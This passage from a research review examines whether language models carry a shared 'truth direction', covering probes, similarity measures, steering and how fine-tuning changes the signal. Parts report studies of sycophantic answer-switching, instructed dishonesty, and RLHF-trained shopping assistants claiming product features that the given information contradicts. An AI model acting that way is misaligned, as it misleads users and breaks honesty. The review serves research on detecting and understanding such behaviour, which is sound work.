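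Averages over very different datasets can be misleading, though. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, 49 per cent for subtraction and only 40 per cent for SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Of these datasets, SciQ is the closest to what Hase's team used. Mean-difference probes generalised better from easy questions to hard ones than the other linear probes did, which fits the idea that a rough average of a few examples is enough. Probes of middle layers gave the most reliable results, while probes of later layers sometimes followed the model's output, including Bob's mistakes.

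The 75 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears. Mallen and colleagues trained and tested each probe within a single dataset, so a direction that worked across difficulty levels could still have been specific to cities or to sums. The models had also been fine-tuned on correct answers to Alice's questions, which may have strengthened a direction that was weak or inconsistent in the base model. Hase's explanation depends on the direction in the base model, before any such training.

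### One probe for many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a single truth direction that would work on tasks not used to find it. They first confirmed that a probe trained on one dataset transfers poorly. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions was right 82 per cent of the time on other questions from the same set, but averaged 54 per cent on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing.

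They then trained one probe on 41 datasets, covering 14 kinds of task, and tested it on three kinds they had left out: factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. In the chat version of Llama-2-7b, the mean-difference probe was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for asking the model directly whether each answer was correct. The Llama direction also worked on a fine-tuned copy of the model. In the base version of Mistral-7b, the probe reached 77 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the better of two methods that used the model's output. The base model matters more here because its direction can only have come from pretraining.

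For many tasks without ready-made wrong answers, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing ones, so a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of falsehood. That can't explain all the results, because the Llama probe was right 83 per cent of the time on SciQ, whose questions come with their own wrong answers.

Accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose as the team added more kinds of training task. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. But ten examples from each of 41 datasets is 410 examples, and their variety made the probe general, so this result doesn't show that ten examples from one dataset would be enough. A single dataset tends to have quirks that correlate with correct answers, and a probe learns these along with truth. Across many datasets, the quirks differ and partly cancel out. Ten third-grade science questions have very little variety,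 so if fine-tuning on them picks out a direction the way training a probe does, that direction should be closer to the narrow TruthfulQA probe's than to the general probe's.

### Probes that fail on a new task

Orgad's team studied four models on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences that test for gender bias. They found that the tokens containing the answer most clearly signal whether it is correct. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they would read the activations at "Hartford" rather than at the end. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

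Even these better probes mostly failed on other datasets. They carried over between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise did no better than a simple measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason why probes transfer between some tasks and not others. They trained probes on a model's answers to seven datasets, covering general knowledge (four), biology (one) and arithmetic (two). Probes transferred well within a group of three factual-recall datasets and poorly between most of the others. They then compared each pair of probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right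 angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and another set of factual questions was above 0.7. More similar pairs tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

They also tested whether combining several tasks would produce a direction that generalises. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh gave substantially worse results than training on the seventh itself. A more flexible classifier, which could route inputs among 16 small networks, did no better on the held-out task than a plain linear probe. They then built a probe for the seventh task as a weighted sum of the other six, choosing the weights with the seventh task's own labels. This also fell short, so the other six probes did not contain everything the seventh used.

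### What a direction from school science can do

*Correctness Is a Direction* is closer to the experiments of Hase and colleagues, because it scores multiple-choice options and uses only fifty training examples. The researchers computed the mean-difference direction on the harder part of ARC, then used it to choose answers on other tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

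| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| High-school biology (MMLU) | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry (MMLU) | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history (MMLU) | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with a direction from TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The gains in biology and history support the hypothesis. A direction from school science helped with older students' exams, including in history, which has almost nothing to do with science. The chemistry results are weaker, and the direction made Llama perform worse.

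HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a short description. Its right answers are natural continuations rather than truths, so failure there is only weak evidence against a truth direction. Poor transfer to TruthfulQA is stronger evidence, because its right answers are true. A direction from ARC gave only a fraction of the improvement there that a direction from TruthfulQA did, perhaps partly because the ARC direction combines truth with common belief, and the two conflict on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA direction may track style instead. The researchers interpret it as separating measured answers from overconfident ones, and a direction could detect a cautious style without any knowledge of the facts. This would also explain why Liu's TruthfulQA probe was nearly useless elsewhere.

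How well the ARC direction worked also depended on the form of the answer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3 per cent accuracy. The model's default answer gave 36.0 per cent, and a perfect choice would have given 46.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the poor result to the mismatch between short exam options and free-form replies.

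### Statements that require counting or arithmetic

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* kept the knowledge fixed and varied how much a model has to do with it, whereas most tests of difficulty change what the model has to know. All of its factual statements are about which country a city is in. The simplest are like "The city of Paris is in France". Negated statements and pairs joined by "and" are the next step up. The harder ones involve counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

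In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the simplest statements worked well on negated and joined ones in the middle layers and beyond. They also worked on lists of two cities, probably because the model can check both without counting, but much less well on lists of five. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, close to guessing, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about which counts were right, but most of it lay along a different direction from the one the two-city probe used. Tests on lists of every length in between showed that the probes' accuracy on their own task dropped as soon as the list had three cities.

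Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two and worse still on three, and even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Probes could read the truth of simple facts in the early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic and counting statements only in much later ones. If a model's answer draws on one layer, the truth of a simple fact may already be available there when the truth of a calculation is not.

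Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good. A probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of simple statement about cities. When the prompt asked the model whether each statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0, and probes trained on two-operation sums reached 0.96. So a sum and a fact about a city can share a direction when the model can judge each in a single step. The shared direction seems to stop working once the model has to keep track of intermediate results.

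Longer lists also make longer sentences, so sentence length could explain some of the failure. The researchers read only the last token, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters. A bigger model may be able to count five cities as easily as an 8-billion-parameter model checks two. The boundary would then depend on how hard a question is for the particular model, as Kordi's comparison of difficulty measures also suggested.

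### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

The claim that truth has separate directions in different tasks rests partly on low cosine similarities between those directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, co-authored by Hase, argues that this is the wrong measure. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model used for the main experiments, the data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Cosine similarity counts all 8,192 equally, including thousands that have no effect on the probe's classifications.

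The proposed replacement weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. For two probes with weights $u$ and $v$, and with $S$ as the covariance matrix of all the test activations, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

$$\frac{u^T S v}{\sqrt{(u^T S u)(v^T S v)}}$$

Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probe A has weights $(1, 5)$ and probe B has $(1, -5)$. The two probes rank statements almost identically, because the first entry typically moves a probe's score by 1 and the second by only 0.05. Their weighted similarity is 0.995, but their ordinary cosine similarity is $(1-25)/26$, or −0.92, which makes them look like near opposites. If B's weights were $(-1, 5)$, the probes would rank statements in nearly opposite orders and their weighted similarity would be −0.995, but their ordinary similarity would be 0.92.

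Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure predicted how well a probe trained on one would work on the other with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Probes trained on definitions classified facts about the world with an AUROC of 0.99, although ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs of domains. In simulations with known directions, the weighted measure had an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, while ordinary cosine similarity had an $R^2$ as low as 0.01.

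The figure of 0.98 is less remarkable than it sounds. The formula divides the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data by the product of their standard deviations, so the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If probe B classifies the test data almost perfectly and probe A gives nearly the same scores, A will classify them well too. The result shows that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer, but it adds no evidence of a shared truth signal beyond the transfer scores themselves.

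*Correctness Is a Direction* reports that the ARC and biology directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B are nearly at right angles, with a similarity below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction improved biology answers by 20 points, almost as much as it improved answers on ARC. The biology direction, which was estimated from a small and noisy set of questions, did not improve biology answers at all. The low similarity is probably due more to this poor estimate than to how the model represents biology.

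Even with fifty examples, sampling error can make two estimates of the same direction look different. The estimated ARC direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 entries and is 9 times as long as the typical standard deviation of one entry, so its squared length is 81 in units of that standard deviation squared. Sampling error accounts for about $1536/50 \approx 31$ of this, leaving 50. Two estimates of the same direction from different questions would therefore have a cosine similarity of only about $50/81$, or 0.6. The same rough calculation gives 0.4 for the small Llama model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity between the ARC and TruthfulQA directions was −0.02, well below 0.6, so those two do seem to differ.

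Azizian and colleagues' evidence that truth directions for different tasks are at right angles is weaker than their title suggests. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the number in their Qwen model, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Values of 0.2 or 0.4 would be low for a single shared direction but far too high for unrelated ones. They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that most pairs of tasks shared less than 15 per cent of their remaining entries. But when several entries contain the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

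### A spectrum from general to specific

Some probes still fail to transfer after the measure is corrected. To explain this, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains, through those that work in a few, to those that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain finds a mixture of them.

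The researchers built datasets for five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor) and ethics. Probes trained on any one type classified the other four well. This is broader transfer than Marks and Tegmark tested, although the datasets may have made it somewhat easier. For the first four types, a language model turned true claims into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so in all four datasets false statements were more likely than true ones to contain "not". A text-only check like Garg's would measure how much this helped. Each ethics example instead described an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

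All these probes failed on two sets of lies. In the sycophancy set, the model first answered a science or mathematics question, then got it again from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this set. In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements went against what the user expected and counted as lies. The probes again did little better than chance.

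The sycophantic answers may not have been lies. A model may treat a doctorate in mathematics as evidence and change its estimate of what is true, in which case a truth probe would be correct not to flag the answer. The 70-billion-parameter model switched in 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it had been more confident, which is consistent with either flattery or honest deference. A probe trained on sycophancy separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, so the activations contain some information about the difference. The gap between sycophancy and the other types was smaller in the base models.

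When the researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, it worked well on every one, including both sets of lies. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it. But one probe could work on every domain without any shared signal. Suppose the model represents truth along a different direction in each of five domains, all at right angles, with true and false statements $4\sigma$ apart along their domain's direction. A probe for a single domain would be 98 per cent accurate there. A probe that adds up the five directions would be about 81 per cent accurate in every domain, and close to 98 per cent if each domain's activations barely vary along the other four directions. It would do no better than chance on a sixth domain with its own direction.

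Azizian and colleagues saw this kind of success but drew the opposite conclusion. A single probe trained on all seven of their tasks did almost as well as seven separate probes, and so did the sum of those seven probes. They took this as a sign that the directions are at right angles and so do not interfere with each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that its general direction may be a combination of specific ones, which would explain why steering along it did not help.

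For the prompt about a dishonest person, the joint probe has to give true statements the score it gives false statements everywhere else. It therefore can't be detecting truth in the plain sense, and is perhaps detecting something closer to whether the model is doing what the situation calls for. A direction for plain truth should get this set completely wrong, with an AUROC near 0.

Removing directions provides better evidence for the spectrum. After the researchers removed everything the domains shared, new probes still classified their own domain with high accuracy but were close to chance on the others. When they erased information about one type of truth and trained new probes on another, those probes worked on some of the remaining domains and failed on others. These results are hard to explain with either a single direction or a fully separate one for each domain.

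The spectrum accounts for some of the evidence for separate directions. Low cosine similarity is now a weak argument for them, and a probe may fail to transfer between two tasks only because it learned too many quirks of the first. But testing on a task left out of training is the right way to look for a shared signal, and Azizian's probes also failed on a seventh task after training on six. Liu's probe passed a similar test after training on 41 datasets, though with only about 70 per cent accuracy in Llama-2-7b. Most likely, a shared signal exists but is fairly weak outside simple factual claims, and isolating it takes varied examples.

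### Which easy-to-hard gains this could explain

Some questions are hard because few people know the answers. A shared truth direction could explain transfer to these questions if the model already encodes the answers. High-school biology is harder than school science in this way, as are many of the college questions in Hase's experiments. Ten examples from one exam would reflect some of its quirks as well as truth, but this does little harm if the test questions come from a similar exam with the same quirks. The format and style that easy and hard questions share may therefore be part of why easy examples work so well.

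Other questions are hard because they take several steps, as many problems in college mathematics and physics do. The results on counting and arithmetic suggest that a direction from simple questions will be of little use here if the model has to answer at once. It might help more if the model writes out its reasoning, because each step could be a simple claim that the model can judge separately. A shared direction might then contribute to the gains on GSM8k, where the examples showed worked solutions. But nobody has shown that it carries over to steps the model writes itself, and the ARC direction's failure on free-form answers is a reason to doubt that it does.

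A third reason a question can be hard is that many people believe a wrong answer. On easy questions, the true answer is usually also the one most people believe, and the ARC direction gave only small gains on TruthfulQA. If the hardest questions in Kordi's ranking include many that people commonly get wrong in this way, we should expect poor transfer to them even from a model with a good truth direction.

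If the hypothesis is right, these differences mean that easy examples should recover more of the gap on a college exam's recall questions than on its questions that require calculation or have a popular wrong answer. The overall SGR cannot test this prediction. If easy examples helped equally with all three types, a shared truth direction would be a poor explanation of the gain.

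## Interventions inside the model, before and after fine-tuning

Researchers also change a model's activations while it runs to test whether its answers depend on the truth direction, which probes alone can't show. If Hase's explanation is right, changing the truth signal should change the answers, and the effect should be larger after the model is fine-tuned on a few examples than before. Researchers have tested the first prediction many times but have hardly tested the second.

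### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Marks and Tegmark first had to locate the relevant information in the network. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt with two labelled statements, one saying that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and one saying that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE). The prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and left the label for the model to fill in. They then ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the activations.

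In the next step, called patching, the researchers reran the model on the Chicago prompt but replaced a single activation with its counterpart from the Toronto run. The model still answers FALSE if that activation has no influence on the label, but TRUE becomes more likely if it carries the deciding information. They repeated this for every token and layer, each time recording the difference in log probability between the two labels.

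Three groups of activations mattered. The first was at the name of the city and probably represents the city. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model has already selected a label, since converting these activations directly into words gives "true" or "TRUE". The third was in between, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. An activation at the full stop can't depend on anything later in the prompt, so the model had computed something about the whole statement before it reached the request for a label. Marks and Tegmark took this to be the statement's truth and trained their probes on this third group.

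Patching replaces a whole vector, though, and the vector from the Toronto run may encode much more than whether the statement is true. So patching can locate the important information without identifying what it is.

### Steering along a truth direction

Steering changes the activation along one direction only. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They added this vector to the middle group of activations when the model read a false Spanish translation, and subtracted it when the translation was true. None of the probes had trained on Spanish. For false statements, they measured the effect as

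$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The signs stand for true and false statements, and the asterisk marks the value after steering. Suppose $PD$ is 0.4 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises the second figure to −0.1. The effect is then 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real true ones.

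| Probe's training data | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
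| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction computed from statements about cities or numbers could therefore reverse most of the model's judgement about Spanish words. The mean-difference direction usually had the largest effect.

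Geometry may explain why logistic regression did so badly in the smaller model. If a probe's direction is at an angle $\phi$ to the actual difference between the averages, the scaled vector covers only $\cos^2\phi$ of the distance from false to true. In the earlier example with eight statements, the angle was 31 degrees, so steering with the logistic regression direction would cover 74 per cent of the distance. At 70 degrees it would cover 12 per cent, which is close to the effect of 0.13 in the table. A probe at that angle can still classify well, because classification only requires statements to fall on the correct side of a boundary.

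The last row of the table weakens the claim that the model was using truth. That direction came from nonfactual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet it made the model treat false statements as true about as well as most of the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true Spanish translations are nearly always more probable than false ones, but they list the result among the questions they couldn't answer. Steering on negated translations, where truth and probability conflict, would have been a better test. The number comparisons are somewhat reassuring, since they have little to do with which words usually go together. But adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish but its direction much less effective in the 13-billion-parameter model, and nobody has explained why.

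Adding a vector also shows only that a model responds to the signal, not that it needs it. To test need, researchers remove the direction. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 along the direction, they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h - \hat r\,(\hat r^T h)$$

which leaves everything else in place but makes all statements identical along $\hat r$. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses both operations on yes-or-no questions about simple facts. Adding the direction to a false statement should turn "No" into "Yes", and removing it from a true one should turn "Yes" into "No".

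In all these experiments, the task in the prompt is to say whether a statement is true, which a model can't do well without some sort of truth signal. To answer Hase's questions, a model has to give the name of an enzyme or the answer to a sum, and it might do that without using the signal at all.

### Steering answers to ordinary questions

Kenneth Li and colleagues had already tried steering on open questions in 2023, with a method called inference-time intervention. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and shifted those outputs along truthful directions as the model generated text. They trained and tested on the same benchmark, TruthfulQA, which is why Marks and Tegmark chose to steer on a topic their probes had not seen.

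*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) has the same limitation, because it took a truth vector from half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other half. One method of training the vector into the model raised multiple-choice scores by an average of 6.6 points in both Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, while another method using the same vector lowered performance. As the ARC and TruthfulQA directions showed, a vector that works on TruthfulQA may have little to do with correct answers on other datasets. *Truth Neurons* (2025) found that suppressing a set of neurons linked to truthfulness lowered accuracy both on the benchmark used to find them and on other benchmarks. This suggests that models need those neurons to answer accurately, although suppressing neurons can also damage a model in ways unrelated to truth.

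The test closest to the hypothesis is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, because it compares general and specific directions on questions the probes had not seen. The researchers used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type taken from another question, such as one person's name with another's. They then added a truth direction to the output of layer 15 and measured how much it changed

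$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

The directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are very small. If a model gives the correct answer four times the probability of the wrong one, an increase of 0.05 makes the ratio 4.2 to 1 and a decrease of 0.07 makes it 3.7 to 1.

The effects were also largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. In those cases, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general one subtracted about 0.11. When the model favoured the wrong answer, neither had much effect. The specific directions made wrong answers less likely without changing the probability of correct ones. The researchers describe the interventions as changing the model's confidence but not reliably changing its answers.

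They offer two explanations for the failure of the general direction. The first is that SimpleQA contains only factual questions, while the general direction also reflects sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The second, mentioned earlier, is that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones. If the second explanation is right, it contradicts Hase's account fairly directly, because the model would have no common signal to answer from.

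However, the experiment doesn't test Hase's explanation very well, because that explanation depends on a separate truth mark for each possible answer. The experiment adds the same vector whichever answer the model is scoring, so it can't mark one answer as true and the other as false. At most, it can push the model into a generally more truthful state. By contrast, Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed the mark on one particular statement. The SimpleQA result is therefore evidence against a general truthful state that a vector can switch on, but much weaker evidence against a model comparing the marks on different answers.

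### Taking back a wrong answer

Models sometimes give wrong answers that they could have recognised as wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used such answers to test whether truth signals affect what a model does when it hasn't been asked about truth. They asked three instruction-tuned models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately. A model might name Hillary Clinton, for instance, but give her birthplace correctly when asked for it. They then put the wrong answer into the model's reply and let it continue writing. The models took back at most 26 per cent of these answers.

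Yang and Jia trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to ordinary trivia and science questions, then applied it to the model's activations just after a wrong answer. The probe predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but much better whether the model would retract it. They call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. A model can apparently have the knowledge that would show an answer to be wrong and still represent that answer as correct while writing it.

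When the researchers subtracted the mean-difference vector at only the last token of the answer, the models took back over 70 per cent of their answers, whether right or wrong. Adding the vector brought this close to zero. Part of the effect came from what the model wrote next. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped straight after the answer 74 per cent of the time. With the vector subtracted, it almost never stopped there and often added details such as a birthplace, which could expose a mistake.

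Steering still worked when the researchers added the word "is" to force the model to continue. To see why, they copied parts of the steered model's attention into an unsteered model. Copying the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token counts, had little effect: the model took back 59 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 57. Copying the value vectors, which determine what information those tokens pass on, raised this to 98 per cent, the same as full steering. Steering seems to change how the model represents the answer, and attention then carries that change to later tokens.

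This is better evidence for the first prediction than the TRUE and FALSE labels are. The researchers derived the vector from trivia and science questions, and it had a large effect on a behaviour they hadn't used to find it. It also had some effect on mathematics. When they subtracted the vector at the point where Llama-3.1-8B made a mistake in a GSM8k solution, the model went on to reach the correct answer in 20 per cent of cases. But taking back an answer is still a kind of judgement about it, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal helps a model choose the right answer in the first place, which these models had failed to do.

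### The same direction before and after post-training

If fine-tuning connects answers to a truth signal from pretraining, that signal should still be present after fine-tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on a large collection of instructions (the SFT version), and Meta's fully post-trained Instruct version. They calculated a mean-difference direction in each and found the three very similar. They then used the base model's direction on the other two versions.

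Each row of the table tests a direction derived from the other five kinds of statement. The steering effect is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model assigns all its probability to the opposite label, so the figures aren't comparable with Marks and Tegmark's.

| Statements | Probe accuracy on Instruct: own direction (%) | Base direction (%) | Steering effect in base model | Steering effect in Instruct: own direction | Base direction |
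|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2 | 95.1 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well in the Instruct version as the Instruct version's own direction did. The same was true of the SFT version and the Mistral models. Pretraining therefore produced the direction, whatever it represents, and post-training changed it little.

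The same table can be used to test the second prediction, although Du and colleagues don't do so. If post-training made answers depend more on the truth direction, steering should have a greater effect afterwards. Averaged over the six kinds of statement, the effect of each model's own direction was 0.74 in the base model, 0.80 in the SFT version and 0.76 in the Instruct version, which is at most a slight increase. But every prompt contained four labelled statements, and perhaps these examples were enough to create the dependence in the base model, leaving little for post-training to add. Measuring the same effect with no examples in the prompt would test this.

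There is also some doubt about what these directions represent. Du and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its label. Marks and Tegmark had found that the late layers represent the label at that position, and had avoided it for their probes. Du's direction may therefore partly represent that the model is about to write "TRUE". The word means the same thing before and after post-training, so a direction for writing it could easily stay the same too.

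Du and colleagues also patched activations from one version of the model into another. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained versions, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. This is compatible with the hypothesis, but suggests that large-scale post-training does more than connect existing signals to the output.

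A direction doesn't always survive post-training. Models also have a direction for refusing harmful requests, which Du and colleagues tested in a similar way. Adding the Instruct version's own refusal direction made it refuse 100 per cent of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8 per cent. Without intervention, the Instruct version refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's left it at 95 per cent. Post-training evidently built much of the refusal mechanism. These methods can therefore detect a change when there is one, so the stability of the truth direction isn't just an artefact of the methods.

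### What fine-tuning does to the signal

Two studies found that the signal itself improved after fine-tuning, whereas much of the evidence so far fits a simpler picture in which the signal stays fixed and the answers come to match it. Liu and colleagues, who had trained probes on 41 datasets, also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7b to judge whether answers were correct. They then applied the probes to the fine-tuned model without retraining them. On kinds of task that neither the probes nor the model had been trained on, accuracy rose from 69.2 to 75.2 per cent for the logistic regression probe and from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent for the mean-difference probe. The fine-tuned model's own judgements were right 77.7 per cent of the time.

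This could mean that the model had become better at telling true from false, or that the probe was picking up the model's verdict. The model's new task was to give a verdict on each answer, and the probe read the last token before it did so. If the probe was picking up the verdict, the verdict must have been represented partly along the old direction, as we should expect if fine-tuning uses an existing signal. Liu and colleagues ran no interventions, so they could not tell whether the verdict depended on that direction.

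Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to say after each answer whether it was correct, using 1,934 examples for one set of questions and 1,550 for the other. The share of wrong answers the model took back rose from 26 to 85 per cent on the first set and from 15 to 90 per cent on the second. The steering vectors found before fine-tuning still worked. Subtracting them made the model take back every wrong answer and nearly every right one, while adding them reduced the share of wrong answers it took back to 28 and 58 per cent. The probes trained before fine-tuning also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones more accurately afterwards.

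The truth signal controlled whether the model took back its answers both before and after fine-tuning, and there is no clear sign that its control became stronger. Adding the vector almost completely stopped the original model from taking back answers, but only partly stopped the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning changed the signal itself, which then agreed better with the facts the model could recall when asked about them separately. This is still elicitation, because the model already had the knowledge, but it differs from the process Hase and colleagues proposed, in which the signal is already right and the answers do not reflect it.

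In Ackerman's *Representation Tuning* (2024), ordinary fine-tuning seemed to bypass the signal. Ackerman extracted an honesty vector from the chat version of Llama-2-13b, using true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. He then trained one copy of the model in the ordinary way to choose the right label for true and false statements, and another mainly to bring its activations closer to the honesty vector. Both copies improved slightly on simple facts, but the first copy's activations were less aligned with the vector than the original model's, so Ackerman suggested that it was using "a different mechanism".

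The two copies also generalised differently. A language model judged the copy trained on the vector more honest than the original on 65 per cent of 20 morally awkward questions, and less honest on 15 per cent. For the copy trained on labels, both figures were 30 per cent. If training on labels alone had made the model rely on a general honesty signal, that copy should have become more honest too. This result deserves little weight, because there were few questions and the vector partly represents the instruction to play an honest or dishonest character. The original model was also already good at the task, so training on labels may have had little left to elicit. But the result does show that training on correct answers won't necessarily push a model towards the direction researchers have in mind.

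### Training that weakens the link

Post-training can also separate kinds of falsehood that the base model represents together. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one. The researchers think this may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic, because if a model no longer represents giving in to a user as saying something false, whatever discourages falsehood won't discourage giving in. They did not test this by steering. The result doesn't conflict with Du's, which concerned only simple facts, because the direction for simple facts can stay the same while the representation of another kind of falsehood moves away from it.

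Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what happens when training rewards something other than truth. They used Llama models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers people rate highly. The models acted as shopping assistants for users who wanted a product with a certain feature. The information given to the model confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature, ruled this out, or left the question open.

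Before this training, Llama-3-8B generated the claim that the product had the feature in 12 per cent of cases where the feature was absent and 21 per cent of cases where the information was missing. These figures rose to 68 and 85 per cent afterwards. The association between the facts given to the model and the claims it generated fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

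That measure compares claims with facts, so by itself it can't distinguish a model that has stopped reporting what it knows from one that has become confused. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked the models multiple-choice questions about each product and took the probability of the answer as the model's belief. They defined an index of indifference to truth as

$$1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. A sincere model has an $r$ near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. After training, the index rose by 0.285. The models seem to have kept track of the facts while letting them count for less in what they said.

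Liang and colleagues measured belief from the model's answers, not its activations, so their study doesn't show what happened to any truth direction. It does show that the connection between what a model knows and what it says can become stronger or weaker. Correct answers to ten exam questions might strengthen it, and rewards for pleasing customers clearly weakened it. These results support Hase and colleagues, whose explanation requires that training can adjust this connection separately from knowledge.

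### Fine-tuning as a single added vector

If a few examples elicit an existing ability, the change they make to the model could be very simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found such a change in a different setting. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks from which models had learned more than the examples stated. For instance, a model trained to choose the risky option in various scenarios may describe itself as fond of risk, although no example used the word "risk".

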